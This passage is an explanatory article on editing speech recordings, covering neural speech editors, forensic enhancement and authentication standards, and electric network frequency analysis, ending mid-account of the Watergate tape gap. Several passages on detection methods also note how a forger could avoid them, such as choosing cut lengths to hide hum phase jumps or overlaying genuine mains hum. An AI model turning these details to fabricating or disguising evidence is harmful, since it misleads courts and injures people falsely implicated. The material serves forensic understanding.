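# Editing audio and video recordings: enhancement, redaction and tampering with evidence

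## What counts as a recording, an edit and evidence

An audio or video recording is sound or moving pictures that a device captured and stored as events happened. People edit recordings for ordinary reasons, such as cutting hesitations from a podcast or blurring a bystander's face before a police force publishes footage. The same software can delete a word, put an answer after a different question or generate speech that nobody spoke. When a recording may serve as evidence in a court or a workplace inquiry, somebody has to decide which changes are acceptable and how to detect the others.

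Much of the vocabulary comes from forensic laboratories, particularly from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), an American body whose members write guidance by consensus.

### How sound and pictures become files

A microphone turns air pressure into a varying voltage, and a digital recorder measures that voltage at fixed intervals. Each measurement is called a sample. An audio CD holds 44,100 samples a second for each channel, each a 16-bit number. The sampling rate limits the highest pitch a recording can hold, because *r* samples a second capture frequencies only up to *r*/2. The bit depth, which is the number of bits in each sample, limits how finely the recording distinguishes loud from soft. Video is a series of still frames, 25 a second under the European PAL standard and 29.97 under the American NTSC standard. Each frame is a grid of pixels with values for brightness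 and colour.

Raw samples take up a lot of space. Two channels of CD sound need 44,100 × 16 × 2 bits, or about 1.4 million bits, a second, while a pocket dictation recorder may store stereo sound at the same sampling rate in 64,000 bits a second. The recorder does this by compressing the sound with a codec, the algorithm that encodes and decodes the data. Lossless compression lets the decoder rebuild the data exactly, but according to SWGDE's *Technical Overview of Digital Video Files* (2026) it generally only halves the file size. Lossy compression shrinks the file much more by discarding detail, which cannot be recovered from the compressed file.

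Lossy video codecs also save space by reusing picture data across frames. An I-frame holds a complete picture, a P-frame holds mainly what has changed since earlier frames, and a B-frame interpolates from earlier and later frames. The decoder fills in much of a P-frame or B-frame with picture data from neighbouring frames, and SWGDE warns that a viewer can miss small changes within a single frame as a result. Even untouched camera footage is therefore partly reconstructed. The encoded streams are stored in a container, such as an MP4 or AVI file, which may also hold metadata such as the date and device model.

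Editing software normally decodes a file into samples and frames, applies the changes and encodes the result again on export. If the codec is lossy, the export discards more detail, even in parts the user didn't edit. SWGDE advises against compressing received files any further and prefers uncompressed or lossless formats for work in progress. Some programs can trim a file without decoding it, but they still write a new file.

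### Originals, copies, hashes and custody

The original recording is the first file or tape that the recording device made, kept unaltered. Copying a tape adds noise, so no copy of it is exact, but a computer can copy every bit of a digital file, and SWGDE's *Best Practices for Forensic Audio* treats such a duplicate as equivalent to the original. Examiners can therefore set the original file aside and do all their processing on an exact duplicate, called a working copy. A version converted to another format is not an original, however similar it sounds.

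An examiner can confirm that two files match by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short number that software computes from the whole file. Its length is fixed, so the common SHA-256 method gives 64 characters for either a four-second memo or a feature film. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, as *ENF Analysis and Metadata Consistency*, DSU Digital Sound Design's course notes on audio forensics, explains. The comparison cannot show what changed or how much. It also offers no protection if the only copy of the hash is kept with the file, because anyone who alters the file can compute a new one.

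A hash therefore needs a chain of custody, the documented history of who held a recording, when, and what they did to it. SWGDE wants that history to account for everyone who handled or processed the evidence and to include shipping documents and tracking numbers.

An example in SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Audio Authentication* shows how much one export can change a file. The original came from an Olympus pocket recorder, and its header, the block of data at the front, listed the maker, the model and version 8 of the Windows Media Audio codec. The examiners opened a copy in the audio editor Adobe Audition, removed a portion and saved the rest as a new file. The new header listed Adobe Audition and version 9.2 of the codec, but not the recorder. The audio was about 0.22 seconds shorter, yet the file had grown from 39.6 to 43.1 KiB. Its hash under the older MD5 method, which had started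 with 21ac0bcd, now started with 45d1c46c. SWGDE says this header pattern applies only to Olympus files of that format, and other combinations of recorder and editor leave different traces.

### Six edits to one phone call

The following example is invented. An auditor telephones a manager about a payment and records the 12-minute call. Traffic is audible throughout. At 4:10 the auditor asks, "Had you seen the invoice?" and the manager replies, "Yes, on Monday." At 5:30 the auditor reads out an account number. At 7:40 the auditor asks, "Did you approve the payment?" and at 7:42 the manager says, "I did not approve the payment."

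Reducing the traffic noise is enhancement, meaning processing intended to make a recording easier to hear or see. The definition in SWGDE's *Digital & Multimedia Evidence Glossary* (2016) covers both intelligibility and ease of listening. The software estimates which part of the sound is noise and turns it down, so nearly every sample in the call may change. Where traffic and voice share the same frequencies, it turns down some of the voice too. Someone who hears only the processed copy cannot judge how loud the street was, or tell whether a consonant is faint because the manager mumbled or because the filter weakened it. Enhancement tools built on machine learning may also add detail that was not in the recording.

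Muting the account number is redaction, which removes or masks part of a recording so that nobody can recover the private information in it. The software overwrites a few seconds of samples with silence or a tone and leaves the length of the call unchanged. Listeners can no longer hear the digits, but they also cannot check whether the muted section contained anything else. The released file must not contain the original samples, so turning down the volume in an editing project that still contains the sound does not count as redaction.

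A 40-second export, from 7:20 to 8:00, is a clip, meaning a shorter continuous extract. The only change inside it is the loss of whatever re-encoding discards. The other 11 minutes and 20 seconds are missing, so the listener cannot know whether the manager took the answer back at 9:00, or which payment the two of them had been discussing. One common objection listed in SWGDE's *Practical Considerations for Submission and Presentation of Multimedia Evidence in Court* is that an exhibit contains only part of what the practitioner acquired. A condensed video that drops stretches from the middle contains joins, so it is not a clip in this sense. SWGDE's *Considerations for Release of Synopsis Videos for Public Review* gives separate guidance on condensed versions.

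To delete "not", an editor removes about a fifth of a second and joins the two ends. The join, called a splice, connects two pieces of recording that were not originally adjacent. The manager now says, "I did approve the payment," which sounds natural because English uses "did" for emphasis. Every remaining sample is a real recording of the manager, and the listener cannot tell from the words alone that one is missing. The edit may still leave physical signs. *Partially Edited Audio* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of editing methods and defences against them, mentions abrupt boundaries and mismatches in background sound or in the traces that mains electricity leaves in a recording.

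Reordering swaps two of the manager's answers, so the one at 7:42 now follows the question about the invoice. The auditor asks, "Did you approve the payment?" and the manager replies, "Yes, on Monday." The edit needs several splices but removes no words, so the transcript's word count stays the same, and the call still lasts 12 minutes. The listener can no longer tell which question the manager was answering or how long the manager hesitated before answering.

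Speech synthesis goes beyond rearrangement because it generates samples that no microphone captured. With enough of the manager's speech, software can build a voice clone, a synthetic voice that sounds like a particular person, and use it to insert the word "whole" so that the manager says, "I did not approve the whole payment." That sentence suggests that the manager approved part of the payment, and a listener cannot know whether the manager ever said the added word. A recording like this, with some portions altered and the rest genuine, is called a partial edit. Some systems generate the new word and splice it in, while newer neural systems generate it to fit the sound on both sides. Zhang and colleagues point out that one family of neural editors often reconstructs the entire recording, so even the words that nobody meant to change pass through the encoder and decoder.

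The amount of signal an edit changes is a poor guide to its effect. At the CD sampling rate, one channel of the call holds about 31.8 million samples. Noise reduction may change nearly all of them without changing the meaning of any sentence. Deleting "not" removes about 8,800, or one in 3,600, and reverses the manager's answer. The type of operation is also a poor guide. Zhang and colleagues observe that replacing a word can correct a mispronunciation or turn "I won the election" into "I stole the election".

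### Integrity, authenticity and truth

A recording has integrity if nobody has changed the file since a given moment, usually when an investigator acquired it. It is authentic if it is what someone claims it to be. What the speaker says in it is true if it matches the facts. People often confuse integrity, authenticity and truth when they argue about recordings, although each can hold without the others.

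Suppose the auditor deletes "not" on Monday and gives the file to a lawyer on Tuesday, who immediately computes a hash. The hash will match at every later check, so the file's integrity holds from Tuesday on, but the recording is still a forgery if the auditor presents it as what was said on the call. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication* makes the same distinction for pictures, stating that a hash can verify that a copy is identical to its source file but not that the scene is genuine. Even if the manager had in fact approved the payment, which would make the forged sentence true, the recording would be no more authentic.

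A recording can also be authentic even if its hash doesn't match the original's. The noise-reduced copy has a different hash, but an examiner who presents it as a noise-reduced copy and can explain each processing step is describing it correctly. Admission under the American federal rule likewise depends on whether an item is what its proponent claims.

An unaltered original can still contain a false statement. If the manager approved the payment but denied it on the telephone, the recording is authentic and has integrity, but the denial is false. Video can similarly mislead through staging, the physical alteration of a scene before it is filmed. The file itself may be unaltered, so SWGDE suggests comparing the picture with the real scene or with other images of it.

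What authentication can establish depends on what is claimed about the recording. In the Olympus case, one party said that the recording was continuous and the other said that somebody had paused the device. The time stamps in the header showed that the session lasted 36 seconds, but the recorder had captured only 4 of them. The examiners concluded that the file was consistent with an original from that model of recorder, and that it contained a pause and restart at about 2.7 seconds. The file could therefore be an original even though the recording was not continuous. For this reason, SWGDE recognises no general test for whether a recording is "authentic". An examiner first has to know what the recording's maker says about it and what the other side alleges.

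### Where the views part

Zhang and colleagues argue that what counts as fake depends on disclosure, on consent and on what the people relying on a recording take for granted, and that a detector cannot observe any of these from the waveform alone. That leaves open where legitimate editing ends and who should police the line. Five answers compete:

- The forensic view accepts a change if the examiner works on a copy and documents each step well enough for another examiner to repeat it.
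- On a more permissive view, a cut is honest when the editor marks it and keeps the full recording.
- Some hold that deception makes an edit into tampering, whichever operation the editor used.
- Supporters of provenance records want software to write every edit into the file, so that its history travels with it.
- The most restrictive view places duties on the makers of editing tools, which should require consent from the people recorded and refuse some requests.

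Several of these disagreements depend on facts. If AI enhancement invents detail instead of recovering it, a fully documented, repeatable process can still mislead. If software or a careful listener can reliably detect a changed word, more can be left to later inspection, and less depends on keeping records or refusing edits at the time of editing. Measures against forgery may give people more grounds for calling a genuine recording fake, so it also matters what they gain by doing so. If the existing rules of evidence deal adequately with altered recordings, the case for placing new duties on software makers is weaker.

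## How software rewrites recorded speech from a transcript

The evidence an examiner can find in an altered recording depends on how the software altered it. In a conventional audio editor, the user finds and selects a word by looking at the waveform and listening. In a transcript-driven editor, the user changes the written transcript, and the software cuts or synthesises audio to match. Someone with no audio training could delete "not" from the auditor's telephone call by selecting the word in the transcript and pressing a key.

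### Finding each word in the sound

The software first runs a speech recogniser to produce the transcript, which may contain mistakes. *SSR-Speech* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a speech editor of that name, tested the recogniser Whisper on unedited clips from audiobooks, YouTube videos and podcasts. Whisper's word error rate was 4.7%, or about one error in every 21 words. Traffic noise would probably make the auditor's call harder to transcribe. If the recogniser missed the word "not", the transcript would reverse the manager's answer before any editing.

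The next step, forced alignment, works out when each word begins and ends. The aligner takes the transcript as given and breaks its words into phones, the individual sounds of speech. It divides the recording into short frames and calculates how well each frame fits each phone. It then assigns each frame to a phone, keeping the phones in transcript order, so that the total fit is as good as possible. For a recording of *N* frames and a transcript of *M* phones, this produces *M* durations that add up to *N*. Adding up the durations before a word gives its starting time.

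The aligner might place "did" from 7:42.10 to 7:42.30, "not" from 7:42.30 to 7:42.50 and "approve" from 7:42.50 to 7:42.95. But a speaker's tongue moves towards the *n* of "not" before "did" is finished, so no single instant separates the two words.

### Deleting "not"

In the simplest deletion, a plain splice, the software removes the samples between 7:42.30 and 7:42.50, usually adding a very short crossfade to prevent a click. It generates no new speech, and everything after the cut moves a fifth of a second earlier.

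Deleting a word can leave a trace only at the join. If a car was getting louder as the manager spoke, its volume jumps there. Any mains hum the recorder picked up may jump too. With a supply of 50 cycles a second, a cut of 0.200 seconds removes exactly ten cycles and the hum continues in step, but a cut of 0.195 seconds removes nine and three-quarter cycles and leaves a break in the wave. Xue, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Speech Editing Detection and Content Localization via Prior-Enhanced Audio LLMs* that deletion defeats the usual method of marking suspicious frames, because the altered content is no longer in the signal.

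Some newer editors generate sound even for a deletion. Cutting "not" puts "did" directly before "approve", and the manager would have pronounced the end of "did" differently before a vowel. *VoiceCraft* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an editor that handles this by discarding a small margin on each side of the deleted word and generating new sound to fill the gap. SSR-Speech, which builds on VoiceCraft, uses a margin of 0.12 seconds. In the auditor's call, it would discard everything from 7:42.18 to 7:42.62, including more than half of "did" and about a quarter of "approve". The altered sentence, "I did approve the payment," relies on a stressed "did", and most of that word would be synthetic.

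### Inserting "whole", from VoCo to infilling

To make the manager say "I did not approve the whole payment," the editor needs the word "whole," which may not be in the recording. If the manager said it elsewhere in the 12 minutes, the software can copy it from there, and every sample in the result will come from the original recording. But the copied word keeps its original pitch and background noise, which may not match the audio around its new position.

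Adobe demonstrated another way at its annual conference in November 2016, with a prototype called VoCo. The presenter typed new words into the transcript of a recording, and the software played them in the recorded speaker's voice. Adobe did not release VoCo as a product. *dots.tts.edit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, published in 2017, as a combination of speech synthesis, retrieval, voice conversion and waveform assembly. Voice conversion makes speech in one voice sound like another.

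Descript, an American software company, made a commercial editor controlled mainly through the transcript, so that deleting text cut the matching sound. In 2019 it bought Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company, and introduced Overdub, a feature that let users type a correction and hear it in a clone of their own voice.

Systems like VoCo synthesise a word and then splice it in. Peng and colleagues explain that the result often sounded unnatural because the software generated the new word without reference to the speech around it, so its pitch and rhythm didn't match and the joins were audible. In the auditor's call, the clean, synthetic word "whole" would interrupt the traffic noise for about a third of a second. An examiner might find the joins at either end and marks of synthesis in between.

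*EditSpeech* (2021) reports an early system that took account of the speech on both sides of an edit. In its listening tests, 15 people rated English samples for naturalness and 20 rated Chinese ones. The system beat others that synthesised the new words separately and then joined them to the recording, and in most cases it also beat one that made less use of the surrounding speech.

### The infilling objective

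Filling a gap to suit the speech before and after it is called infilling. During training, the software hides part of a real recording and adjusts the model until it predicts the hidden part well. If *x*(gap) is the hidden sound, *x*(rest) the sound around it and *y* the full transcript, training raises the probability

*p*( *x*(gap) | *x*(rest), *y* ),

where the vertical bar means "given". To insert "whole", the software replaces *y* with the edited transcript and opens a gap between "the" and "payment". The model then generates sound that is probable given the new text and the rest of the call.

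Infilled speech tends to blend in because the surrounding sound includes the manager's voice, the telephone line and the traffic, so a probable filling includes them too. The software uses only the sound that remains, not what the manager said in the missing section, so the word "whole" and the traffic noise under it are both invented.

VoiceCraft and SSR-Speech fill the gap with codec tokens, which are numbers that represent sound. Their codec, Encodec, is a neural network that turns every 20 milliseconds of sound into four tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possible values. The first token roughly describes the sound, and each of the other three corrects some of the remaining error. A second network predicts the missing tokens from left to right, much as a chatbot predicts text.

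A left-to-right model can normally use only earlier speech, but an edit must also fit the speech after the gap. VoiceCraft solves this by moving the gap to the end. If frames 2, 3 and 4 of a six-frame recording are missing, it reorders the sequence as 1, 5, 6, 2, 3, 4 and inserts markers to show where the missing frames belong. The model then has frames 1, 5 and 6 before it predicts frame 2. The probability of the new passage is the product of the probabilities of each prediction step, and training minimises the negative logarithm of that product. An end marker marks where the new passage is complete, so its length need not be set in advance.

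Voicebox, the system that Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Voicebox*, developed at Meta, generates all the missing frames together. It represents sound as 100 frames a second, each recording the energy in 80 frequency bands. For an insertion it keeps the durations of the existing phones, and a separate model predicts durations for the three phones in "whole". The main model then turns random noise into speech by a method called flow matching. In training, the software mixes a sample of noise *x*₀ with real speech *x*₁ to get

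*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *x*₀ + *t x*₁,

leaving out a tiny constant, and teaches the network to predict the direction *x*₁ − *x*₀ that leads from noise to speech. In use, the software starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction as *t* goes from 0 to 1. Fewer than ten evaluations of the network can give very good speech, according to Le and colleagues, so the method is fast.

Meta withheld Voicebox from the public because of concerns about misuse, according to the survey by Zhang and colleagues. A year later, Peng and colleagues released the code and weights of VoiceCraft, so anyone could run it. They also published RealEdit, a set of 310 test edits to clips lasting 5 to 12 seconds. When listeners compared VoiceCraft's edited clips with the original recordings side by side, they preferred the edited version for naturalness 48% of the time. In a separate test with 20 listeners, SSR-Speech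 scored 4.12 out of 5 and the real recordings 4.14. Listeners in these tests judged how natural a short clip sounded and were not asked to find a changed word. A colleague who knew the manager, or who had been on the call, would have more information to help them spot one.

### Why words that nobody changed may lose their original signal

VoiceCraft, a codec-based editor, inserts new tokens among the old ones and decodes the whole sequence into a waveform, so the listener hears a reconstruction of even the unchanged words.

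VoiceCraft's decoder reconstructs each second of sound from tokens that take up only 2,200 bits (50 frames, four numbers a frame and 11 bits a number). One second of raw sound takes up 256,000 bits, at 16,000 samples a second and 16 bits a sample. The decoder fills in the missing detail from patterns in its training data. The output has no sound above 8,000 cycles a second, which is half the sampling rate.

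This affects how an examiner can use the original. After a plain cut saved without loss, the examiner can line up the two files and see that the samples match until 7:42.30 and again from just after the join, offset by a fifth of a second. After a codec edit, the samples differ throughout the processed passage, so a mismatch no longer shows which word was changed. SSR-Speech was trained on clips of 2 to 15 seconds, so a tool built on such a model would probably process only a sentence or two and put the result back into the longer file.

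An editor can keep the original signal around an edit by cutting the new word out of the codec's output and pasting it into the original recording. *PartialEdit* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used this method to build a collection of altered speech for testing detectors. A language model changed one word in each transcript, and four neural editors each produced 43,358 altered utterances. A program that predicts how listeners would rate naturalness gave average scores of 3.53 to 3.71 for the full codec output, 3.80 to 3.90 after pasting, and 3.88 for the genuine recordings. Pasting brings back the joins that infilling was meant to remove, but by this measure they reduced naturalness less than the codec did. Pasting can help a podcaster preserve sound quality, and it can also help a forger leave as much real signal as possible.

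SSR-Speech feeds the original waveform of the unedited parts into its decoder. This raised voice similarity slightly, from 0.922 to 0.929 (1 is a perfect match), and helped more with noisy clips. SSR-Speech also hides a software-readable watermark in the frames it generates. Voicebox uses no codec tokens, but it also rebuilds the waveform. It copies the frequency data for unchanged words, then runs a vocoder, a program that turns such data back into sound.

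### Editors that follow written instructions

Many infilling editors still depend on an aligner to find the gap, but in 2026 researchers published several systems that work without one. In *CosyEdit*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing text-to-speech model to edit speech without external alignment. *FireRedAudio* (2026) describes a model that deletes, inserts and replaces words in response to a free-form request. Its developers tested it without specifying where in the recording the edit belonged.

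The most detailed control comes from dots.tts.edit, which the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu developed with university researchers. The user marks up the transcript to show what should change and where. One instruction can replace "meeting" with "concert", make the next three words sound happy and insert a pause. Several of these operations change only the delivery. Someone could use them on the auditor's call to put a pause before "not" and make the manager sound anxious. The transcript would still read "I did not approve the payment," so comparing it with the original transcript would not reveal the edit.

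The model generates a new waveform for the whole utterance, so the unmarked words may change too. Wang and colleagues tested for this with a benchmark of 2,081 edits, which measures whether the software made the requested change and whether it preserved the words, timing and voice elsewhere. They report that dots.tts.edit did best on both measures among the open systems they tested, but they designed the benchmark themselves.

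They also compared the documented features of nine recent systems, including their own. Seven could change words at a chosen point, and five of those had public code and weights. Only dots.tts.edit offered local control of pitch, speed and pauses. Someone who runs one of the public models at home is not subject to any checks that a commercial service applies before an edit.

Editing by plain-language request remains less reliable. *AuK Technical Report* (2026) presents an open model that combines speech generation with editing by instruction, and a faster version that needs four generation steps. The report acknowledges that the model doesn't fully understand unconstrained requests. AuK still works better when other software first identifies the type of task and expands the user's prompt.

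Editing has also spread well beyond speech. *Audio Editing in the Era of Foundation Models* (2026), by Pan, Fan and colleagues, surveys the wider field. According to *Game Sound-Effect Completion with Event-Level Transformation Hints* (2026), the survey separates methods that train a model for editing from methods that reuse a general audio model without further training. With the second approach, people can edit audio using a model that was not built for editing.

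### Ordinary uses

Most published work on speech editing is aimed at content creators. Kässmann, Liu and Liu (2024), in *Speech Editing*, list mispronunciations, missing words and stuttering among the problems that speech editing can fix. A podcaster who says "2015" but means "2016" can type the right year into the transcript instead of recording again. Removing "um" is easier, since it usually takes only a cut. But removing every hesitation from the auditor's call would also remove the evidence that the manager had hesitated.

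Infilling can repair a word spoiled by a cough or a car horn. Voicebox discards the noisy stretch and generates it again from the transcript and the clean speech around it. This works well for an audiobook because the script shows what the narrator was reading. If a horn had sounded over "not" in the auditor's call, the repaired audio would contain whatever word the user believed was there.

Dubbing needs a voice that can speak another language. Le and colleagues gave Voicebox three-second samples of speakers in six languages and had it read text in each of the others. On average, a speech recogniser got 5.2% of the words wrong, against 10.9% for YourTTS, an earlier system. Voicebox's voices were also closer to the originals. In video, the speaker's lips no longer match the new words. Editors have long hidden this by cutting to another shot, but lip-synchronisation software can now redraw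 the mouth in each frame to match the new sound, which adds invented material to the picture as well.

Voice clones also help people who have lost their speech, for example through motor neurone disease or surgery on the larynx. Software can use recordings of a person's earlier speech to build a clone that reads out what they type. In an unaltered recording of an interview with such a person, all of the person's speech could be synthetic, even though they chose every word.

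## The forensic view that every change must be documented and repeatable

Forensic examiners filter out wind, raise quiet voices and convert files between formats, and courts then hear the results as evidence. Examiners regard these changes as legitimate if the original survives unaltered, the examiner works only on a copy, the notes record every step and setting, and another examiner who follows the notes gets the same result. These conditions don't limit how much of the signal may change.

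The main argument for this view is that the other side can check the work without trusting the person who did it. Suppose an examiner reduces the traffic noise in the auditor's call, and the manager's lawyer suspects that the filter weakened the word "not". A second examiner can apply the same filter to the original with the same settings and compare the two results. If they differ, the notes are wrong or incomplete. If they match, the remaining dispute is whether the filter suited the recording. The second examiner can also try a different filter, because the original still contains everything the first one removed. Without the notes and the original, the lawyer could only ask the first examiner what happened.

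### What examiners write down

SWGDE's *Best Practices for Enhancement of Digital Audio* (2025) gives the most detailed instructions for processing. The examiner makes a working copy, finds the passage of interest and assesses what makes it hard to hear. The examiner then chooses the treatments and their order, which matters because each step changes the input to the next. SWGDE suggests repairing clicks and distortion first, then separating sound sources, reducing steady noise and reducing varying noise, and finally treating echo, harsh consonants and differences in loudness. Examiners may depart from this order.

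For each step, the examiner records the process, its settings, the program and its version, and the part of the recording treated. The version matters because an update can change what a setting does. For the auditor's call, an entry might show that the examiner applied a filter to remove sound below 120 Hz (cycles per second) between 7:38 and 7:46. Screenshots and the program's history log can be part of the notes.

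SWGDE also tells examiners to listen to the residue, the sound a filter has removed. Speech in the residue shows that the filter is removing some of the voice along with the noise. In the auditor's call, this check might show that the filter had removed the *t* of "not" with the traffic noise. Where samples are missing, SWGDE offers no repair and asks examiners only to note where the gap is and how long it lasts, whereas an infilling editor would generate new sound there.

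SWGDE requires results to be repeatable and reproducible only "to the extent that they are perceptually consistent", so two enhanced copies may have different hashes if they sound alike. Some programs add a little random noise when they export a file, and a rule requiring identical files would reject these harmless differences. But SWGDE's rule relies on listeners, and SWGDE acknowledges that they can disagree about how clear a recording is.

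In its general guidance on forensic audio, SWGDE recommends testing the playback and processing equipment with a known signal, called a control, before running any evidence through it. If the control fails, the laboratory must find the faulty part before it runs the evidence. SWGDE also recommends a written policy for cases where an examiner and a reviewer cannot agree.

### American, European and engineering standards

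In the summer of 2026, SWGDE's *Published* list had version 2.5 of the general audio guidance (2022) and version 2.0 of the enhancement guidance (2025), but still had version 1.3 of the authentication guidance (2018). The 2018 revision only added three references, and the one before it was editorial, so the authentication methods date from 2016, the year Adobe demonstrated VoCo. They include no test designed for synthetic speech.

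The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) has its own manual on the authenticity of digital audio. Fraunhofer IDMT, the research institute of one of the manual's main authors, describes it in an announcement, *European forensic experts have published for the first time a practical guide*. The manual covers examination methods, equipment, quality principles and training, and is meant to bring European laboratories into line with one another. Fraunhofer IDMT also recommends it for checking material on social media, whereas SWGDE wrote its general audio guidance to help examiners introduce evidence in court.

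The Audio Engineering Society (AES), an international professional body, divided the subject between two standards. AES27 (AES, 1996) covers the storage, transport and labelling of recordings, but not authentication or enhancement. AES43 (AES, 2000) sets a minimum procedure for authenticating analogue tape, which includes examining it under a microscope. Both standards remain in force, but the society has stopped revising them.

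AES (2023) announced work on a digital counterpart because phones and doorbell cameras had replaced tape in most cases. According to AES, many members of the working group felt the following year that SWGDE's guidance already covered the subject. The group turned instead to helping consultants and one-person laboratories apply ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. The minutes, AES's *SC-03-12 meeting, Online, 2024-10* (2024), record advice that the new document should discuss error rates "but with caution".

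### How an authentication examination proceeds

An examiner authenticating a recording first asks which device is said to have made it, when, where, with what power source and in whose presence, and then tests those claims as hypotheses. SWGDE tells examiners to guard against information that might bias them, such as one side's theory of the case. Some tests apply to the whole file and others to particular moments, and SWGDE does not allow a conclusion to rest on a single test.

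**File structure and metadata.** The examiner reads the file byte by byte and notes what each block of data contains and where it begins. Editing programs often add, delete or reorder these blocks. Someone may edit a file on a computer and put it back on the recorder before handing it over, so its presence on the device is weak evidence that it is unedited. The examiner therefore compares the file with test recordings from the same device or model.

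In critical listening, the examiner plays the unprocessed recording many times, concentrating on one thing each time: first the voices, then the background, then clicks and other noises from the machine. If a breath stops halfway or the room suddenly sounds larger, the examiner knows where to focus later tests.

A waveform plots amplitude against time, and a crude cut can appear in it as a jump between neighbouring samples. If successive samples are 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and −0.30, the first two differences are 0.01 and the third is −0.42. Software can search a whole recording for such jumps, but a crossfade of a few thousandths of a second smooths them away. A spectrogram plots frequency against time, so it can show a fan's whine stopping abruptly at a join even where the waveform looks smooth.

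To check background continuity, the examiner measures how the signal's power varies over time, looking for missing sound or inserted silence. The examiner also measures DC offset, the small amount by which a recorder's circuits push the average sample away from zero. A passage from a different machine may have a different offset, but the offset may also change on the same machine if someone changes the microphone or moves to another room. SWGDE regards the average offset of a whole recording as rarely conclusive. Sample values can also reveal processing. For example, doubling the volume of a 16-bit recording makes every value even.

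**Repeated compression.** Many lossy codecs convert short blocks of sound into frequency values and round each one to a multiple of some step. If a recorder rounds to multiples of 5, the file contains values such as 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Saving it again with a step of 3 turns these into 0, 6, 9, 15, 21, 24 and 30, so 3, 12, 18 and 27 never appear. Such gaps show that the sound was compressed twice, at least when the two codecs' blocks line up. But a messaging app may have compressed the file again without anyone intending an edit.

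In SWGDE's Olympus case, the examiners used a recorder of the same model as the one said to have made the disputed recording. They made three test recordings on it, one without a break, one with a pause and one with a full stop. They ran every test on both these and the disputed recording, and the disputed pause matched the deliberate one in waveform, spectrogram and power.

The report then states whether the file is consistent with an original, inconsistent with one, or neither. *Analytical Framework for Digital Audio Authentication* (Grigoras, Rappaport and Smith, 2012) proposed a similar scale, with "inconclusive" in the middle. Examiners deliberately say "consistent" rather than "authentic", because a skilled forgery could also be consistent with an original. SWGDE tells examiners to avoid language that implies certainty, except about alterations they have identified.

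### Matching mains hum to a log of the grid

Electric network frequency (ENF) analysis can sometimes show when a recording took place and whether part of it is missing. Mains electricity alternates at about 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, but the frequency drifts slightly, falling when demand exceeds generation and rising when there is a surplus. According to SWGDE's *Electric Network Frequency Discussion Paper* (2014), the drift is the same across a whole interconnected grid while the grid is stable. A recorder that is plugged in, or close to mains equipment, may pick up a faint hum that follows the drift.

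To extract the drift, the examiner keeps only a narrow band of sound around 50 Hz. Software then divides the hum into overlapping windows and finds the strongest frequency in each. A 16-second window can't distinguish frequencies less than about 0.0625 Hz apart, which is too coarse for drifts of a few hundredths of a hertz, so the software fits a curve through the points around the peak to estimate its frequency. It can also use a multiple of the mains frequency, such as 100 Hz, where the drift is twice as large. Higher multiples may help with telephone calls, since ordinary telephone lines remove most sound below about 300 Hz.

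The result is a list of readings *g*₁, *g*₂, … *gₙ*, which the software compares with a log of the grid, *r*₁, *r*₂, and so on. It slides the readings along the log and, for each starting position *k*, calculates the mean squared error:

*E*(*k*) = (1/*n*) Σ (*gᵢ* − *rₖ₊ᵢ*)²

The best match is the position with the smallest error. In an invented example, four readings from a recording are −2, +1, +4 and 0, in hundredths of a hertz above or below 50 Hz. The readings in the log are +2, −1, −2, +1, +3, 0 and −3. At the four possible starting positions, the squared differences add up to 57, 28, 1 and 38. The third position fits best, since only one reading differs there, by one hundredth of a hertz.

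Four readings could match by chance in many places. The auditor's 12-minute call would give 720 readings at one a second, but a year's log has about 31.5 million starting positions, so an examiner has to check how much better the best match is than the second best. SWGDE also wants the method to allow for no position being right, because the recording may come from another grid or from a time that the log does not cover. A slightly fast or slow clock in the recorder shifts all the readings by the same proportion, which examiners can largely correct by subtracting each list's average from its readings.

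Suppose the call began at 14:00:00 and somebody removed the passage from 9:00 to 10:30 in the recording, in which the manager took back an answer. The readings before the cut match the log up to 14:09:00, and those after it match from 14:10:30. The 90-second jump is the length of the missing passage. *Applications of ENF Analysis Method in Forensic Authentication of Digital Audio and Video Recordings* (Grigoras, 2009) presents ENF as a way to find whether and where someone edited a file.

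Deleting "not" removes only 0.200 seconds, too short to detect with a log that has one reading a second. The examiner can look for a jump in the hum's phase (its position within the cycle). A jump appears unless the cut removes a whole number of cycles. At 49.98 Hz, the 0.200-second cut removes 9.996 cycles, so the phase moves by only 1.4 degrees, which noise would easily hide. If editors ignore the mains hum when they cut, about one cut in 18 would leave a jump of less than 10 degrees in either direction. An editor who knows about the test can choose the length of a cut to avoid a jump.

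ENF analysis also depends on a usable hum. SWGDE points out that a recording may contain none, and speech and other sounds are usually much louder. The examiners in the Olympus case found no hum and marked the test not applicable. A copied tape may contain two hums, one from the original recording and one from the copying machine. Because electricity demand follows daily patterns, one noon recording can resemble another. The continental United States has three separate grids, each of which needs its own log, and some archived logs have gaps. Anyone can record the hum from a wall socket, so a forger could overlay a genuine hum on a false recording. SWGDE approved its paper unchanged in 2014 and concluded that the method needed further research.

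Crime+Investigation reports that the Metropolitan Police laboratory in south London had already been recording mains hum for about 20 years. In one trial over an alleged arms deal, defence lawyers argued that the police had joined several clips to strengthen their case. The prosecution called Alan Cooper, an ENF expert at the laboratory, whose analysis supported the police account that the recording was continuous, and the jury convicted the three defendants. An ENF match can be good evidence of whether a recording is continuous, but it cannot settle what a speaker said.

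### The gap in the Watergate tape

AES traces its group's methods to an investigation of a White House tape by six experts: Bolt, Cooper, Flanagan, McKnight, Stockham and Weiss. The tape was of a conversation between President Nixon and his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, on 20 June 1972, three days after burglars broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. Investigators suspected that the two men had discussed the cover-up, but an unexplained buzz had obliterated 18½ minutes of the recording, according to Acoustics Today.

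Nixon's secretary, Rose Mary Woods, testified that she might have caused part of the gap while transcribing the tape. She said she had answered the telephone, pressed the record key by mistake and kept her foot on the machine's pedal, but this could account for only about five minutes. The special prosecutor and the White House jointly proposed the six experts, who reported to the court.

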